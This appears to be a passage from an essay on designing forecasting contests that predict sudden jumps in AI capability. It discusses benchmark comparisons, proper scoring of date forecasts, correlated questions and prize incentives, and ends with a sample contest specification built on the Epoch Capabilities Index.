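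The published index makes the comparison harder to follow. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed and their Brier score was still 0.0173 better than the market price's. The index fell because harder questions had resolved, which raised the average that the institute adds back. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* converted the index into a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters and concluded that the best AI's error was about 50% larger. The superforecasters' actual Brier score was 0.083 on the 57 market questions that they had forecast and that have now resolved. The percentage gap therefore depended partly on the average added back.

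The comparison with the market price avoids most of this dispute because each question has its own current price. A contest on jumps should also renew its reference forecasts each round, including any human ones. Metaculus does this by paying professional forecasters to compete against AI systems every season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

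### What to ask and what to show

The organisers should fix the measure, threshold and trend before anyone forecasts, since each can determine whether a result counts as a jump. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses question templates, such as whether a country's number of protests will rise by at least 10%. A template leaves little room for choices after the event, but it commits the contest to a measure that may stop working. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use and suggests combining several overlapping questions into an index. An index makes the contest less dependent on any one definition, but it costs more and can be dull for forecasters.

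Organisers should name a substitute measure in advance rather than cancel a question when its measure fails. A benchmark may become useless because a new model has solved nearly all of it, so cancelling would remove some of the jumps the contest is about.

Organisers also have to decide what forecasters can see. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring AI systems on their advantage over the crowd, which makes it safe to show them the crowd's forecast. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* instead hid all forecasts while questions were open, so that nobody could copy them. For jumps, it seems best to publish the trend forecasts at the start, since anyone could calculate them, and hide the entrants' forecasts until a round closes. Hiding them prevents individuals from learning from each other, so teams should be able to enter as well. Good Judgment points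 to experiments in which teams consistently forecast better than individuals.

The organisers should show several reference forecasts beside the entries. A forecaster who beats "no jump" may have known only that jumps sometimes happen, while one who beats the crowd's median has added to what others knew. Entrants can advertise whichever comparison makes them look best if all of them are published, so the organisers should name the main one in advance.

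Asking about several thresholds and deadlines shows how large a jump people expect and when. ForecastBench originally asked each data question for eight deadlines, from a week to ten years ahead. Short deadlines give early feedback, but Sempere warns that forecasters may learn from them that things change slowly, which could mislead them over longer periods. With four thresholds and three deadlines, forecasters must also give twelve consistent answers per measure, since a 12-month lead can't be more likely than a 6-month lead by the same date. Metaculus found that even the top AI systems were often inconsistent on linked questions like these.

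### Scoring a date that has not arrived

Many AI questions ask when something will happen. A single predicted date is hard to score while the event is still in the future, so a contest should ask for the probability of each period, including "later or never":

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster P | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Forecaster Q | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% |

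At the end of each year, a forecast's logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what we know so far. P gave a 60% chance of no jump by the end of 2028 and Q gave 85%, so these are the probabilities to score if there has been no jump by then.

| What we know | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| No jump by the end of 2027 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| No jump by the end of 2028 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
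| Jump in 2029 | 1.61 | 1.90 |

The score is proper at each of these dates as long as the organisers chose them in advance, so an early ranking is fair. It is still provisional, because Q leads for two years and then falls behind when the jump comes.

A ranking that counted only events that had already happened would favour whoever gave them high probabilities, as with the Olympiad question. Metaculus avoids this by leaving each question out until its scheduled end, but a ten-year question would then be left out for ten years. With yearly deadlines, every question would have a usable answer after the first year.

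ForecastBench provides a small test of predicting dates by assuming that a trend will continue. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended a straight line to predict that AI systems would match superforecasters in June 2026 on data questions and in March 2026 on market questions. The institute dates the match on data questions to May 2026, and Dominus dates the first higher AI score on market questions to 29 June. The predictions were therefore off by about one month and three months, respectively, well within their wide margins of error.

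People expected a longer wait for AI to beat the overall benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates from a February 2026 report as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. How wrong these forecasts were depends on whether "beat" means a higher score or a statistically clear lead. One respondent pointed out that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually pass by chance. The same problem affects any question about the best model, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

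Kučinskas and colleagues note that a straight line in Brier scores becomes a curve in the Brier Index, so fitting a straight line to the index instead gives a slightly different arrival date.

### Credit for an early warning

Suppose two people give a 5% chance of a jump by the end of the year. One raises it to 60% after six months and the other after eleven, and the jump comes in December. If only the last forecast counts, both have a Brier score of 0.16. If the contest scores each person's forecast on the first of every month and averages the twelve scores, the early forecaster gets 0.53 and the late one 0.84.

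Scoring monthly snapshots of forecasts rewards early warning, but it also rewards people who have time to keep their forecasts current. Metaculus avoided this by opening each question for 24 hours and scoring only the final forecast. This format gives everyone nearly the same information, but it can't show who would have predicted a jump earlier.

Every snapshot should keep the same weight even if the event ends the question early. Consider a two-month question with a 10% chance of a jump in each month, or 20% overall. If the organisers average only over the months in which the question was open, the opening forecast counts fully when the jump comes in the first month and half otherwise. The best opening forecast is then:

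(0.10 + 0.05) / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40) = 27%

The forecaster believes the probability is 20% but expects a better score from saying 27%. With a fixed weight of one half for each month, saying 20% gives the best expected score.

### Twenty questions and one new model

One new model can set records on 20 benchmarks in a day. Suppose 20 questions each have a 10% chance of ending in a jump. One forecaster correctly forecasts 10% for each, and another forecasts 2%.

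| Questions | Chance of no jump at all | Chance that the 2% forecaster has the better Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent ones | 12% | 39% |
| 20 settled by the same model | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

When one model settles everything, twenty questions are no better than one at showing who is right. Most real cases are somewhere in between. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the average of 20 results is about as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

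20 / (1 + 19ρ)

That gives 4.2 for a correlation of 0.2, 1.9 for 0.5 and 1.2 for 0.8.

Metaculus gives linked questions less weight. In a group of *N*, each one gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1), so 20 questions count as 4.2 in total. This in effect assumes a correlation of about 0.2 between them, which is probably too low for benchmark questions that a single new model could settle. Metaculus admits that the right weights are partly a matter of judgement, and they can change the results a lot. In one of its contests, weighting the questions moved one AI system from 18th place to 36th and another from 13th to 6th.

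For jumps, it would be safer to treat each quarter as one observation when calculating margins of error, however many questions it contains. Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. This makes the sample much smaller, but counting each question separately would add little independent evidence.

### Why a single prize rewards extreme forecasts

A proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) discusses a model in which forecasters also want to finish first and typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

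Suppose that ten people enter a contest with one question, and all of them believe that a jump has a 10% chance. Nine say so, and the tenth considers three answers:

| Tenth forecast | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning the only prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 10%, from a ten-way tie |
| 0% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 10% |

Forecasting 0% makes the expected score only slightly worse but raises the chance of winning ninefold. The incentive changes if other entrants do the same. If 19 of 20 entrants say 0%, the last has a 5% chance of winning if they also say 0% and a 10% chance if they say anything higher, even 90%. A single prize can therefore attract both complacent forecasters and alarmists.

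Linked questions make this worse, because one guess can decide the whole contest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting US politics before a presidential election. An entrant who answers every question as if one candidate will win has about an even chance of doing extremely well. An entrant in an AI contest could similarly assume that a particular model will arrive on time. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer.

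Paying everyone according to their score removes the incentive, but small payments attract less attention than one large prize. A lottery can keep the large prize. With ten entrants, each person's chance of winning could be:

10% + (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / 10

In the example, the tenth entrant has a 10% chance of winning if they report honestly and a 9.9% chance if they say 0%. Honesty is now slightly better, but the result depends mostly on luck.

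Metaculus publishes two kinds of logarithmic score, both with higher values for better forecasts. If *q* is the probability given to what happened, then for a single forecast:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*)

peer score = 100 × (ln *q* − average of ln *q* for the other forecasters)

The baseline score measures forecasts against a coin flip and the peer score against the other entrants. Here are both scores for two people who compete only with each other, when the true chance of a jump is 5%:

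| | Says 5% | Says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no jump | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| Baseline, jump | −332 | −564 |
| Baseline, expected | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Peer, no jump | −4.1 | 4.1 |
| Peer, jump | 161 | −161 |
| Peer, expected | 4.1 | −4.1 |

Both people get a high baseline score because it compares them with a coin flip, which is easy to beat when events are rare. The peer score shows the difference between them much more clearly, but it depends on who else enters, so an ordinary sceptic would score very well among alarmists. Whichever score it uses, a contest on jumps also needs its own trend-based reference.

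Both scores are proper, but the way prizes are paid can still distort forecasters' incentives. Metaculus divides tournament prizes according to the square of each person's total peer score. A guaranteed total of 10 earns 100 shares, while an even chance of 0 or 18 earns 162 on average, despite a lower average total of 9. This rewards risk, though less than a single prize would. Sempere raises another problem for questions about very large changes. If AI made everyone enormously rich, a prize would be worth little, so forecasters have less reason to care about being right in that case.

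### A specification for one measure

The rules below would suit a contest that opens on 1 January 2027 and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress sped up in 2024.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Will any AI model released in 2027 be more than six months ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index? |
| Trend | A straight line through the record-setting models of 2025 and 2026, fitted before the contest opens |
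| Lead in months | (model's score − trend value on its release date) / trend's rise per month |
| Eligible models | Publicly available, with results on at least five of the index's benchmarks |
| Data | Epoch AI's figures on 1 March 2028; if the scale has changed, organisers refit the trend to the same earlier models |
| Substitute | METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, with the same trend and threshold rules |
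| Linked questions | Leads of 3, 12 and 24 months; deadlines of June 2027 and December 2028 |
| Forecasts | Monthly snapshots with fixed weights, hidden until each one closes; 0.1% is the lowest probability allowed |

The main question has three reference forecasts:

| Reference | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No jump | 0.1%, the lowest allowed |
| Past breaks in the index | 14% |
| Crowd | median of the January entries, published when that snapshot closes |

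The 14% comes from the index's one clear break in about 19 quarters. Adding half a break and half a quiet quarter to that record gives 1.5 / 20, or 7.5% a quarter. If a break doubles the rate of progress, the lead grows by one month each month, so only a break in the first half of the year would produce a lead of more than six months by December. The chance of at least one break in those two quarters is 1 − 0.925², or 14%. A sharper break could come later and still count, so 14% may be a little low.

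The organisers would report each entrant's logarithmic score, Brier score and threshold-weighted score across all four leads, along with the differences from each reference. The main test would compare the entrant's logarithmic score on the six-month question with that of the 14% reference. It would use only the January forecast, because later snapshots and other thresholds are closely linked to it. The organisers would refit the trend, recalculate the reference and ask the question again every January.

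The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores shows how much more probable one made the actual outcomes. If the reference forecast's probabilities are right every year, a given entrant has at most a 5% chance of ever making the outcomes 20 times as probable as the reference did. The organisers could therefore count a lead as evidence only if it is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. This rule doesn't need the normal approximation, and it stays valid if they check the scores every year.

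| January forecast and outcome | Lead over "no jump" | Lead over the 14% reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, jump | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 50%, jump | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 99.9%, jump | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 5%, no jump | −0.05 | 0.10 |

After a single jump, an entrant who had given it only a 2% chance would have strong evidence against "no jump". But one jump could not provide enough evidence against the 14% reference, whatever chance the entrant had given it. Two jumps would be enough if the entrant had given each a 65% chance and lost little in other years. A sceptic who forecast a 5% chance every year would need 29 years without a jump. With 50 entrants, the lead each one needs rises from 3.0 to ln 1,000, or 6.9, because one of the 50 could easily reach 3.0 by luck.
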